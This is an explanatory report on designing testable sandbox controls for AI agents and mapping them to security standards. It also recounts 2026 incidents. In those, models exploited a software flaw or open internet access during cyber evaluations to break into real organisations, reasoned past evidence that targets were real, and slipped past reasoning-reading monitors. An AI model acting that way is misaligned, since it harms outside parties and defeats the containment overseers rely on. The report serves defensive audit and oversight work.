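# Auditable controls and external attestation for AI agent sandboxes

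## Agents, their configurations and the sandbox failures of 2026

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. The language model only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a program, open a web page or send an email, the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The model then produces the next request, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it.

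What an AI agent can do depends partly on the model and partly on its configuration, which is the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, credentials (passwords and access keys), network rules, approval rules and logging that it runs with. A model that can only read an office calendar might, at worst, cause someone to miss a meeting. The same model could do far more harm if it had the administrator's password to a customer database and an open internet connection. Some people therefore want the configuration to be open to checking, as well as the model. Auditable controls are settings written down so that someone can test them. External attestation means that an independent outsider tests them and signs the result. Whether laws or standards could require both depends on engineering as much as on law, because a rule about a setting can be enforced only if someone can verify that setting.

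The usual tool for enforcing a configuration is a sandbox, a technically isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach and change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute whatever actions a model requests. The agent's commands therefore don't run on anyone's real computer. Network traffic is either blocked or passes through a gate that allows only a few destinations. The agent cannot directly reach credentials kept outside the sandbox. A blocked network route should hold whatever text the model produces, whereas the model may not follow an instruction such as "Do not use the internet." But people can set up a sandbox wrongly or build it on software with a vulnerability.

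Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, set a higher bar for the word. Their AI sandbox is a controlled environment for testing, with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. They put this in symbols:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R),

where U stands for whatever is being tested, E for the model of its surroundings, B for the boundary, C for the inputs and disturbances that the tester controls, M for the monitoring, I for the means of stepping in, A for the preserved evidence and R for the risk that remains. For auditing, B and A matter most. An environment with a good wall and no records falls outside their definition, and rightly so for this purpose: an outsider who arrives a month later needs both a description of the wall and a record of what happened behind it.

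### Words that are easy to confuse

A regulatory sandbox, unlike a technical one, is a legal programme in which a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision. The European Union's AI Act provides for such programmes. Their boundaries consist of permissions and procedures. Singh and colleagues point out that a regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports but cannot by itself provide technical validation. A firm could take part with an agent that has unrestricted internet access, or run an agent in a sealed virtual machine without involving a regulator.

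"Attestation" is similarly ambiguous. An attestation report is an independent practitioner's signed conclusion on whether stated controls or claims meet stated criteria. The practitioner gathers evidence, exercises judgement and takes responsibility for the opinion. Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof, rooted in hardware, of which software a distant machine has loaded, and it involves no judgement. It can show that a server loaded exactly the approved software, but not that approving it was wise. A practitioner can offer some assessment of that decision but can't observe what is in the server's memory at a given moment.

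A control is a safeguard stated so that someone can test whether it is in place and works. "The agent's machine refuses every outgoing connection except to the model" is a control, but "the agent is secure" is too vague to test. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, and an external audit is one done by somebody independent of the organisation being examined. Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process or management system meets a standard. Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial.

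### The incidents of summer 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies measure how good it is at hacking. In a common exercise called "capture the flag", the model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The companies usually run these tests without the safeguards that ship with their products, to see what the model can do on its own, so containment depends mostly on the sandbox. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had reached real outside systems during such tests.

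OpenAI (2026) was the first to disclose a sandbox failure, on 21 July. During an internal test, its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The company later concluded that the models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks, meaning roughly that the models pursued success in ways nobody had intended or authorised.

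That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the testing partner and the affected organisations it could reach on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six had ended in unauthorised access to real organisations, the earliest in April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

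The cause was a misconfiguration that left internet access open in an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several AI developers. Claude, Anthropic's model, had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and wrote that neither knew about the open connection until the review. The models used basic techniques, and the harm included stolen credentials and, in one case, malicious software that 15 outside systems installed from a public repository.

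Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that its engineers invented a company name for one scenario that happened to match a real internet domain. Models that couldn't reach the fictional target sometimes targeted the real domain instead. The other companies' disclosures involved the same flawed setup. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also had internet access when their instructions said they did not. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) in early August. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson said it was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed and not a sandbox escape. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed three incidents on 18 September, all from May.

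### What the models did with an open door

An open connection let the models reach real companies, but Anthropic changed its mind about why the models attacked them. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By 9 September it had run experiments on the transcripts and withdrawn that interpretation. It now found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

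The researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly reasoned that the target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real, though reruns suggested that this was partly luck.

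In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the replica was a simulation and the models' output described it as one before they acted.

According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that its model stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did not regard the conduct as misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic took a similar position in July and abandoned it within six weeks after a closer review, which is a reason to treat Google's conclusion as tentative.

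### What a configuration check could have caught

The open internet connection is the clearest case, because a tester can detect it by trying to reach an outside address from the machine where the agent will run. Anthropic listed validating every internet path before testing among the steps that could have prevented the incidents. By September, it believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

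Reading the agents' transcripts afterwards is a much weaker safeguard than checking the sandbox for the open connection, which could be found whether or not a model ever used it. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who read a thousand at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one. Irregular also puts the rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and says the trouble usually starts hundreds of steps in.

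Checking that a sandbox runs as intended means comparing its running settings with stated ones, and the two companies seem not to have shared a statement. A source told Sabin that the AI developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left each side with its own idea of how tests that typically had internet access would run. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. An inspector who checked the environment only against Irregular's own plan might have passed it, but comparing Anthropic's instructions ("no internet access") with the network settings would have revealed the contradiction in minutes. Instructions are as much a part of the configuration as network rules are, and these instructions were false and did not specify which systems were in scope.

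Record-keeping was another gap. Anthropic's first review used an automated search to identify runs that might have had internet access, but the search missed some. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, among the missed runs. It then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. With a reliable log of each run's network settings, Anthropic should have been able to replace much of that search with a lookup.

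The name clash would have been harder to catch. Irregular checks its invented names against real companies and websites, but it missed this one because the domain was obscure. New domains also appear all the time, so a name that passes the check may match a real domain later.

A check of the sandbox's settings would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had given the test environment no direct internet access, and an inspector would have confirmed this. The weakness was a flaw, unknown at the time, in software that the sandbox relied on. Reading the settings would not have exposed it, though deliberately attacking the sandbox might have. Checking how the company handled its alerts might also have helped. OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access in late May, and that their wider significance was not apparent to the leaders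 who handled a related security incident in early July.

A case at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, shows another limit of checking a sandbox's settings against its plan. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, to mirror the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents misused it. Every setting could have matched the plan, since the problem lay in the plan itself and in the agents' conduct. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and rethought the design of its tests.

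Inspecting settings cannot certify this conduct, but the conduct does bear on which settings deserve trust. Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation, while Mythos 5 barely responded to clues about whether its surroundings were real, so a safeguard that consists only of text may work on one model and fail on the next. Some monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic tried out new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated as true the model's written claim that nothing around it was real. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behaviour reliably.

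Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, phrase limits as orders rather than as claims about the environment, and watch each run live. Anthropic's internal sandboxes also had various misconfigurations, and models had used some of them, though without compromising anything outside.

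These incidents are a poor guide to how ordinary business agents will behave, because the models had orders to attack something and ran without their normal safeguards. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in everyday use. But the underlying mistake could happen to any firm that buys in an agent. A company ran its agent in somebody else's environment, each side had a different understanding of the settings, and nobody tested whether the sandbox was closed. Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own failures, although METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has investigated the OpenAI case with the research group Redwood Research and has agreed to investigate Anthropic's.

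In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with sandbox partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. As a result, the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) became CAISSI, and its project for adapting security controls to AI became COSIS, short for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. So far the federal government has produced only advice. In October CAISSI and two US security agencies published practices for securing test sandboxes, which *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) notes are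 voluntary.

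## Writing sandbox settings as controls an auditor can test

"Contain the agent" is a reasonable aim, but two competent people could disagree about whether a given sandbox meets it. To turn the aim into a control, a company has to add an owner, a setting, a test and a record. The owner is the person who is responsible for the safeguard and can change it. The setting is a value configured on a machine, such as a firewall rule. The test is a procedure that ends in a pass or a fail, and the record is evidence that remains available for the audit. In most of the summer's incidents, the test seems to have been missing.

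### A refund agent and five of its controls

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes in, and the agent looks up the order, decides whether the request fits the retailer's policy, pays the refund and emails the customer. The retailer has pinned the model, so the agent runs on one exact version until someone deliberately changes it. The agent has three tools: order lookup, refund and email. Its machine may connect only to the model provider's server and the retailer's order system, which also makes the payments and sends the emails. The agent's credentials last 15 minutes, a person must approve any refund above $200, a log records every tool call, and a stop switch turns the agent off.

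That is fairly specific, but an auditor would still have to guess at a lot. Does the $200 limit apply to each payment or to each order? How fast must the stop switch work? Here are five of the controls in full:

1. Network: the agent's machine can reach only the two permitted hosts. The head of infrastructure owns this control. The setting is a firewall rule, outside the agent's machine, that blocks every other destination. From inside the agent's machine, the auditor tries both permitted hosts, ten outside addresses of the auditor's own choice, and a name lookup for an outside website. The control passes if the two permitted connections work and everything else fails. The firewall's log of the attempts is the record.
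2. Credentials: the agent's credentials stop working after 15 minutes. The security manager owns this control, and the setting is the lifetime in the system that issues credentials. The auditor takes a new credential, uses it straight away and tries it again after 16 minutes. The control passes if the first attempt works and the second fails. The issuing system's log is the record.
3. Approval: no order receives more than $200 in refunds until a named employee approves. The head of customer service owns this control. The setting is a limit in the order system, which adds up all refunds on the same order. Using test orders, the auditor requests one refund of $200, one of $201, and two of $150 on a single order. The control passes if the $200 refund and the first $150 refund go through and the other two wait for a person. The record gives the amount, the approver and the time.
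4. Log: every tool call leaves an entry that the agent cannot alter. The compliance manager owns this control. The setting is that the order system, rather than the agent's machine, writes the log. The auditor compares a month of entries with the bank's list of refunds and the mail server's list of emails, then tries to delete an entry using the agent's credentials. The control passes if the lists match and the deletion fails. The dated comparison is the record.
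5. Stop switch: the duty manager can stop the agent within 60 seconds. The head of operations owns this control. The switch shuts down the agent's machine and cancels its credentials. Without notice, the auditor asks the duty manager to use it while the agent works through test orders, then tries one of the cancelled credentials. The control passes if no tool call succeeds more than 60 seconds after the duty manager acts. The log shows when the last call succeeded.

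All five settings are outside the model. If the retailer had written "never refund more than $200 without approval" in the agent's instructions instead, a customer could try to override the rule through prompt injection, which means giving a model text that it treats as an order, such as a command hidden in a complaint about a broken kettle. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, considers the problem unfixable and urges controls in the harness, the software and infrastructure around the model.

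### What the tests can show, family by family

Tool permissions determine what the agent can do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists least privilege as its first technical control. This means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. An auditor can try to call a fourth tool, such as one that changes a customer's address, and check that the order system rejects the call. Deciding what the agent needs is harder. A refund tool that can only return money to the card that paid is much safer than one that accepts any bank account number, but each would appear as one tool on the retailer's list. A good control therefore states which inputs a tool accepts as well as its name. Likewise, an email tool that can write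 only to the address on the order can do less damage than one that can write to anybody.

The usual network setting is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist "where possible", with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reports that AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, along with more than 400 colleagues, want models capable of hacking to have no internet access by default.

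Trying addresses is a weak test on its own. If the auditor picks ten addresses at random and the firewall blocks all ten, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of addresses are open, because 0.74 to the power of ten is roughly 0.05. Testing 300 addresses and finding them all blocked lowers that figure to about 1%, but would still almost certainly miss a single exception that an engineer added and forgot. The auditor also needs to read the firewall rules to find that exception. Trying some addresses is still necessary because it shows whether a correct rule was ever switched on.

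Even a perfect allowlist restricts only where traffic goes, not what it carries. The refund agent could email one customer's address to another customer through a permitted host, and the network control would still pass. The NSA's press release on the October practices lists moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems, inside or outside the organisation, among the harms to prepare for.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one stays useful. *Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate on 12 November 2026, lists them among its key actions and also recommends that operators be able to revoke them quickly. It doesn't define "short-lived" as a number, so the retailer had to choose one. An auditor can test that credentials expire after 15 minutes, but not whether 15 minutes is the right limit. Suppose the order system accepts a refund every ten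 seconds. Anyone holding a fresh credential could make 90 refunds of $200 on different orders before it expired, a total of $18,000, without triggering the approval rule. An auditor who ran only the five tests above would miss this gap and pass the agent. The retailer should probably add a cap on total refunds per hour.

Single-use infrastructure means starting a fresh virtual machine for each case and deleting it afterwards. Otherwise, something that one customer's message caused the agent to save could still be there when it handles the next customer. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use machines where possible, and also recommend limiting communication between agents to the intended channels. Johnson adds that the agencies want testers to search for places where agents could leave notes and collaborate in secret. An auditor can easily test whether machines are single-use by planting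 a file during one case and looking for it in the next. But auditors test a company against what it has promised or what some standard requires, so a company that promises less can fail fewer tests. The retailer's specification doesn't require single-use machines, so the refund agent can't fail this one.

The ASD also recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, as GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports. The retailer defines "high-impact" as "above $200". The test shows that a large refund waits for a person, but not that the person thinks about it. If an employee approves 400 refunds a day at two seconds each, the control passes the test but achieves very little. An auditor could include some plainly invalid requests among the real ones and count how many the employee rejects, though somebody would have to decide how many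 is enough. It is also better for the employee's screen to display the order itself than only the agent's account of it, since that account may be wrong.

The other control families depend on logging because most of their records are log entries. A log written by the agent's own machine may miss whatever the agent does by another route, so the retailer has the order system write the log instead. The auditor then compares it with the bank's records. Order lookups don't appear in the bank's records, so the auditor could test those by making 20 lookups and checking that 20 entries appear in the log.

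A complete list of actions may not be enough to support a claim about safety. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot arm on a test stand, where a missing calibration file can prevent an otherwise complete record of forces from supporting a claim that the arm touches things safely. The retailer would have a similar problem if it had a complete list of tool calls but no record of which model version, instructions and network rules were in force. Each entry should therefore include an identifier for the configuration.

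For shutdown, the US agencies recommend mechanisms to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the emergency procedure. The test is worthwhile because the controls interact. If the switch only turned off the agent's machine, a copied credential would keep working for up to 15 minutes, so the retailer's switch also cancels credentials. Deciding when to use the switch is harder. According to Johnson, the US agencies want companies to have "shut down policies" that govern when a model or test should go offline, and want senior executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart. An auditor can check that the retailer's policy contains a definite trigger, such as three refunds in an hour with no matching order, but the retailer decides whether that threshold is right.

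### How far a test of isolation can stretch

The auditor will often run these tests on a copy of the system, because testing the live system could issue refunds on real orders. A pass on the copy may not hold for the live system.

Singh and colleagues have a useful way of answering. They measure the evidence from a sandbox along fifteen dimensions, and which dimensions count depends on the claim that someone wants to make. A claim can then be no stronger than the evidence on the weakest dimension it needs. In symbols:

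strength of claim ≤ min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is the strength of the evidence on one necessary dimension.

They also name six kinds of assumption needed to draw a claim about a deployed system from an experiment. For the refund agent, these are roughly that the copy behaves like the live system (fidelity), the auditor tried enough situations (coverage), the monitors could see what happened (observability), the boundary held (containment), the results carry over to the live system (transfer), and someone with the authority to do so approved the setup and its limits (governance).

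Suppose the auditor grades the evidence from 0 to 3. Containment gets a 3 because the firewall on the copy blocked everything it should have, and observability gets a 3 because the logs were complete. Transfer gets a 1 because nobody has compared the copy's firewall with the live one. The claim "the live agent can reach only two hosts" depends on transfer, so it gets at most a 1. The claim "the copy could reach only two hosts on the day of the test" doesn't depend on transfer, so it can keep its 3. In Singh and colleagues' four worked examples, one of which concerns a tool-using agent, an apparatus can likewise support a narrow claim about an experiment while leaving the claim about deployment weak or unsupported.

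Taking the minimum is stricter than taking an average, which would give the retailer a higher score of 2.3. It is the right rule for security because an attacker needs only one gap, and strong evidence about logs doesn't close a hole in a firewall. However, a person still has to choose the necessary dimensions and grade the evidence, so a company could improve its result by quietly leaving transfer off the list of dimensions. An outsider should probably write that list, or at least see it before the tests begin.

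In this case the retailer can easily raise the low grade. The auditor can run the network test on the live machine because it changes nothing, and can run the credential test there too if it uses the credential only to look up an order. The approval test moves money, so it needs test orders or a copy of the machine.

Singh and colleagues' threat model also covers attacks on the apparatus and on the evidence it produces. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to design security controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They also recommend having people or AI systems deliberately attack the controls before they are used, which is called red-teaming. They recommend AI attackers only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. A red team might have caught the flaw behind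 the Hugging Face break-in. But "the red team failed to get out in two weeks" is a weaker result than "the firewall blocked this connection", because it depends on how good the red team was.

### The American practices

The American document contains ten practices in five stages. Most of them combine something an auditor could test with something that a person has to decide, as the refund agent illustrates:

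| Stage | Practices | What an auditor could test | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff | Whether the firewall blocks outside addresses; whether the retailer held a shutdown drill | Which access the agent needs |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; validating and securing the monitors | Whether a planted refund that breaks the rules sets off an alert | What counts as unexpected |
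| Respond | Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | Whether the log matches the bank's records; how long a stop takes | Whether an oddity is serious enough to stop the agent |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Whether the controls passed their tests before the restart | Whether the repair deals with the cause |
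| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; sharing information publicly | Whether and when notices went out | Who was affected, and how much to publish |

The wording of the technical controls is close to testable, and many of them carry a code that links them to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The main thing missing is numbers. Stopping an agent "rapidly" could mean within one second or ten minutes, and "where possible" lets a company say that something wasn't possible. This is normal for guidance that has to suit many organisations, but an auditor couldn't test the retailer against the ten practices until the retailer had written something like the five controls above.

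One readiness recommendation is to partner with independent external auditors and evaluators, who, as Johnson describes it, would assess both a company's controls and its monitoring. Outside assessment may matter more for monitoring. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on them because there is too much data for people to read. An auditor can't read it all either, so a more practical test is to plant known violations and count the alerts. This test works the same way whether the monitor is a person or a model.

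In a recent example of recovery, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident and named three changes it would make before resuming them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after completing the first phase of the work. An outsider could check such a commitment by comparing the dates of the changes with the date of the restart, but judging whether the changes were sufficient would take an expert.

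The American document's definitions are its most awkward part for an auditor. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The document's examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, so an agent that paid refunds outside the retailer's policy could qualify. But "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, and the agencies count prompt injection as instruction. If the agent paid the same refunds because a customer hid a command in a complaint, the agencies wouldn't treat those payments as the primary cause of a control incident.

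The distinction is sensible because an agent that misbehaves unprompted needs a different repair from one that a fraudster has tricked. However, the payments might look identical in the log in both cases, and it could take days to work out what caused them. The retailer would do better to base its alarms and stop rule on whether money left without a matching order, and leave the cause to the investigation.

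It's also unclear how far the document is meant for retailers. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and say it may also apply to those that deploy such agents. The NSA goes further in its press release and strongly encourages all organisations using these systems to adopt the practices. A shop whose agent handles one complaint at a time is not the main audience, but the technical controls suit it well enough.

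### Australia's exclusion and Canada's playbook

The Australian guidance of 12 November has a narrower scope. It covers testing AI models' hacking ability and integrating them into cyber defence work, particularly where a model has tools, credentials or network access, or where the testers have switched off its safeguards. Two of its four key actions are easy to turn into pass-or-fail tests: limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials, and having an emergency shutdown that the operators have tried out. The other two, which require more judgement, are that an organisation should work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and should use lessons from past incidents to improve later tests. An auditor can confirm that a threat model exists and covers all three of the refund agent's tools, but whether it covers the right threats is a matter of opinion.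 The Australian Signals Directorate also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which an auditor can check by asking where each limit is enforced.

The guidance explicitly excludes securing production environments, the live systems where agents do real work, so it stops applying to the refund agent once the agent serves its first customer. This exclusion is defensible because testers can wipe and rebuild a test environment at any time, whereas a live system has customers waiting and connections to the company's other systems. But a company could follow the guidance fully while testing an agent and then launch it behind a different firewall, which the guidance would not cover.

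For live systems, the agency points to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It covers the broader risks of designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks as ones agents can automate. Small refunds arguably fit that description and large ones fit it less well, which gives some support for a threshold.

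Canada's national AI safety institute has since published guidance on containment itself, developed by researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research organisation (University of Toronto, *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*). The guidance aims to keep agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, summarises the recommendations as ways to restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong. An auditor can check access restrictions with tests like the network and credential checks. Limiting damage also requires deciding how much damage is tolerable, which for the retailer might be a sum of money per hour.

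The Canadian guidance is a playbook that organisations adapt to their own level of risk. This is sensible, because a bank and a shoe shop shouldn't need the same sandbox. But two companies could both follow the playbook and have few settings in common, so an auditor would need each company's risk level and the reasons for it in writing before testing anything.

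## Mapping one control to several standards

The retailer wrote its five controls for its own refund agent, but a customer, insurer or regulator is more likely to ask whether the agent complies with a published standard. A control mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that relates a control in one framework to requirements in another. It is meant to let the retailer reuse evidence, such as an auditor's finding that the agent's firewall blocks everything except two hosts, wherever a standard has a rule about firewalls.

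Three documents will serve as examples. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls in 20 families. NIST wrote it mainly for US government systems, but private companies use it too. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege, and many contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF), which NIST (2024) publishes as voluntary guidance, lists outcomes, such as "Incidents are contained", and the organisation chooses how to achieve them. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and its Annex A contains 93 short controls.

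### How to make a mapping

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's mapping method in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They begin by complaining that many mappings show only that two items are related. A table might link a company's "identity governance" control to AC-2, the SP 800-53 control on managing accounts, without indicating whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. The reader then has to do most of the work the table was supposed to save, by comparing the two documents.

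Under their method, the mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it compares and in which direction, and how complete it will be. The mapper then picks a style of relationship, tries it on a sample of pairs, and asks other experts to review the sample, since one person's reading may be biased. The mapper also writes down a reason for each pair.

One style borrows five relations from set theory. Take the rule "log every refund" and compare it with some others:

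- It is equal to "keep a record of each refund".
- It is a subset of "log every refund and every email", which includes everything in the first rule and more.
- It is a superset of "log every refund above $200".
- It intersects with "log and review every refund above $200". The two overlap, but the first also covers small refunds and the second also requires a review.
- It has no relationship with "lock the stockroom at night".

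The mapper must also state whether the comparison is syntactic (based on wording), semantic (based on meaning) or functional (based on what happens when someone carries out the two rules). The choice can change the result. For example, the CSF's previous version and NIST's Privacy Framework contain almost identical sentences about managing identities and credentials, but one covers authorised "users" and the other authorised "individuals". The sentences intersect in a syntactic comparison but are equal in a semantic one, provided that the two words refer to the same people.

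NIST also maintains the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of machine-readable file formats for controls and assessments. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* describes a mapping file that names the source control, the target control, their relationship and the basis of comparison, and that can include a confidence score. A program could use such a file to list every requirement without a match, or to flag the entries that need review after a standard changes.

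The word "subset" can mislead, though. NIST's own example compares "Implement TLS" with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above" (TLS is the encryption that protects most web traffic). On wording, NIST classes the first rule as a subset of the second, because the second adds a version number. On function, NIST classes the first as a superset, because four versions of TLS satisfy it and only two satisfy the second. Both answers are right. If rule A contains every demand in rule B, then every system that satisfies A also satisfies B:

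Req(B) ⊆ Req(A) implies Sys(A) ⊆ Sys(B),

where Req is the set of demands in a rule and Sys is the set of systems that satisfy it. A stricter rule has more demands and fewer systems that meet them, so the relation reverses.

Anyone who reuses evidence has to get the direction of the mapping right. A company that runs TLS 1.0 satisfies the first rule and fails the second, but a program that read the label without the basis could credit the company with satisfying both. NIST considers syntactic comparison the best suited to automation, but two rules can share most of their words and still lead to different results on a machine.

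### The refund agent's controls in three standards

The mapping below is meant only to show the retailer's auditor how far evidence for the retailer's controls would help to demonstrate compliance with the three documents. It compares controls and requirements by meaning, so "subset" means that the standard's requirement includes everything in the retailer's control and more. It also assumes that the retailer has put its own values, such as two hosts and 15 minutes, into each requirement. SP 800-53 often leaves blanks for such values, and the other two documents are broad enough to need them too.

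The table has three rows besides the five controls. Two cover other settings in the retailer's specification, which limits the agent to three tools and pins its model. The third is an aim that the retailer has not yet turned into a control.

| Retailer's control | SP 800-53 | CSF 2.0 | ISO/IEC 27001 Annex A | What the retailer's evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only two hosts reachable | SC-7(5): subset | PR.IR-01: subset | A.8.20: subset | Incoming traffic; the rest of the network |
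| Credentials expire after 15 minutes | IA-5: subset | PR.AA-01: subset | A.5.17: subset | How the retailer issues and protects credentials |
| A person approves refunds above $200 | AC-5: intersects | PR.AA-05: subset | A.5.3: subset | Other duties that the retailer should separate |
| Unalterable log of every tool call | AU-9 and AU-12 together: subset | PR.PS-04: intersects | A.8.15: subset | Whether anyone monitors or analyses the log |
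| Stop within 60 seconds | IR-4: intersects | RS.MI-01: intersects | A.5.26: intersects | The rest of the response to an incident |
| Only three tools available | AC-6: subset | PR.AA-05: subset | A.8.3: subset | Everyone else's access |
| Running configuration matches the approved one | CM-2 and CM-6 together: subset | PR.PS-01: subset | A.8.9: subset | The retailer's other systems |
| Every refund fits the retailer's policy | AC-6(9): intersects | DE.CM-09: intersects | A.8.16: intersects | Whether a permitted refund was right |

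The network row looks like the best match, but it covers only part of SC-7(5). myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception* reproduces SC-7(5), which requires an organisation to deny incoming and outgoing network traffic by default and allow it by exception. The retailer's auditor tested only outgoing connections. If the retailer added a rule and a test for incoming traffic, its control would equal SC-7(5) for that machine. It would still be only part of PR.IR-01, which concerns protecting networks and environments from unauthorised access and use. The examples in Cloudaware's *PR.IR-01* include dividing a network into segments and checking the health of devices before they connect.

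A match also doesn't show that a standard requires the control. NIST groups its controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and SC-7(5) is only in the moderate and high baselines. If the retailer had to meet only the low baseline, SC-7(5) wouldn't require it to restrict the agent's outgoing traffic.

Without the assumption about values, most of the subsets would become intersections, because a company could satisfy SC-7(5) with an allowlist of 500 hosts. For the same reason, if a supplier assured the retailer that its agent meets SC-7(5), the retailer still would not know how many hosts the agent can reach.

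Other rows depend on how each standard divides up the subject. SP 800-53 has one control for creating log records (AU-12) and another for protecting them (AU-9), so the retailer's logging control intersects with each and is a subset only of the two together. ISO/IEC 27001 covers both in A.8.15. The CSF's PR.PS-04 requires log records to exist and be available for monitoring, but does not cover whether the agent can alter them.

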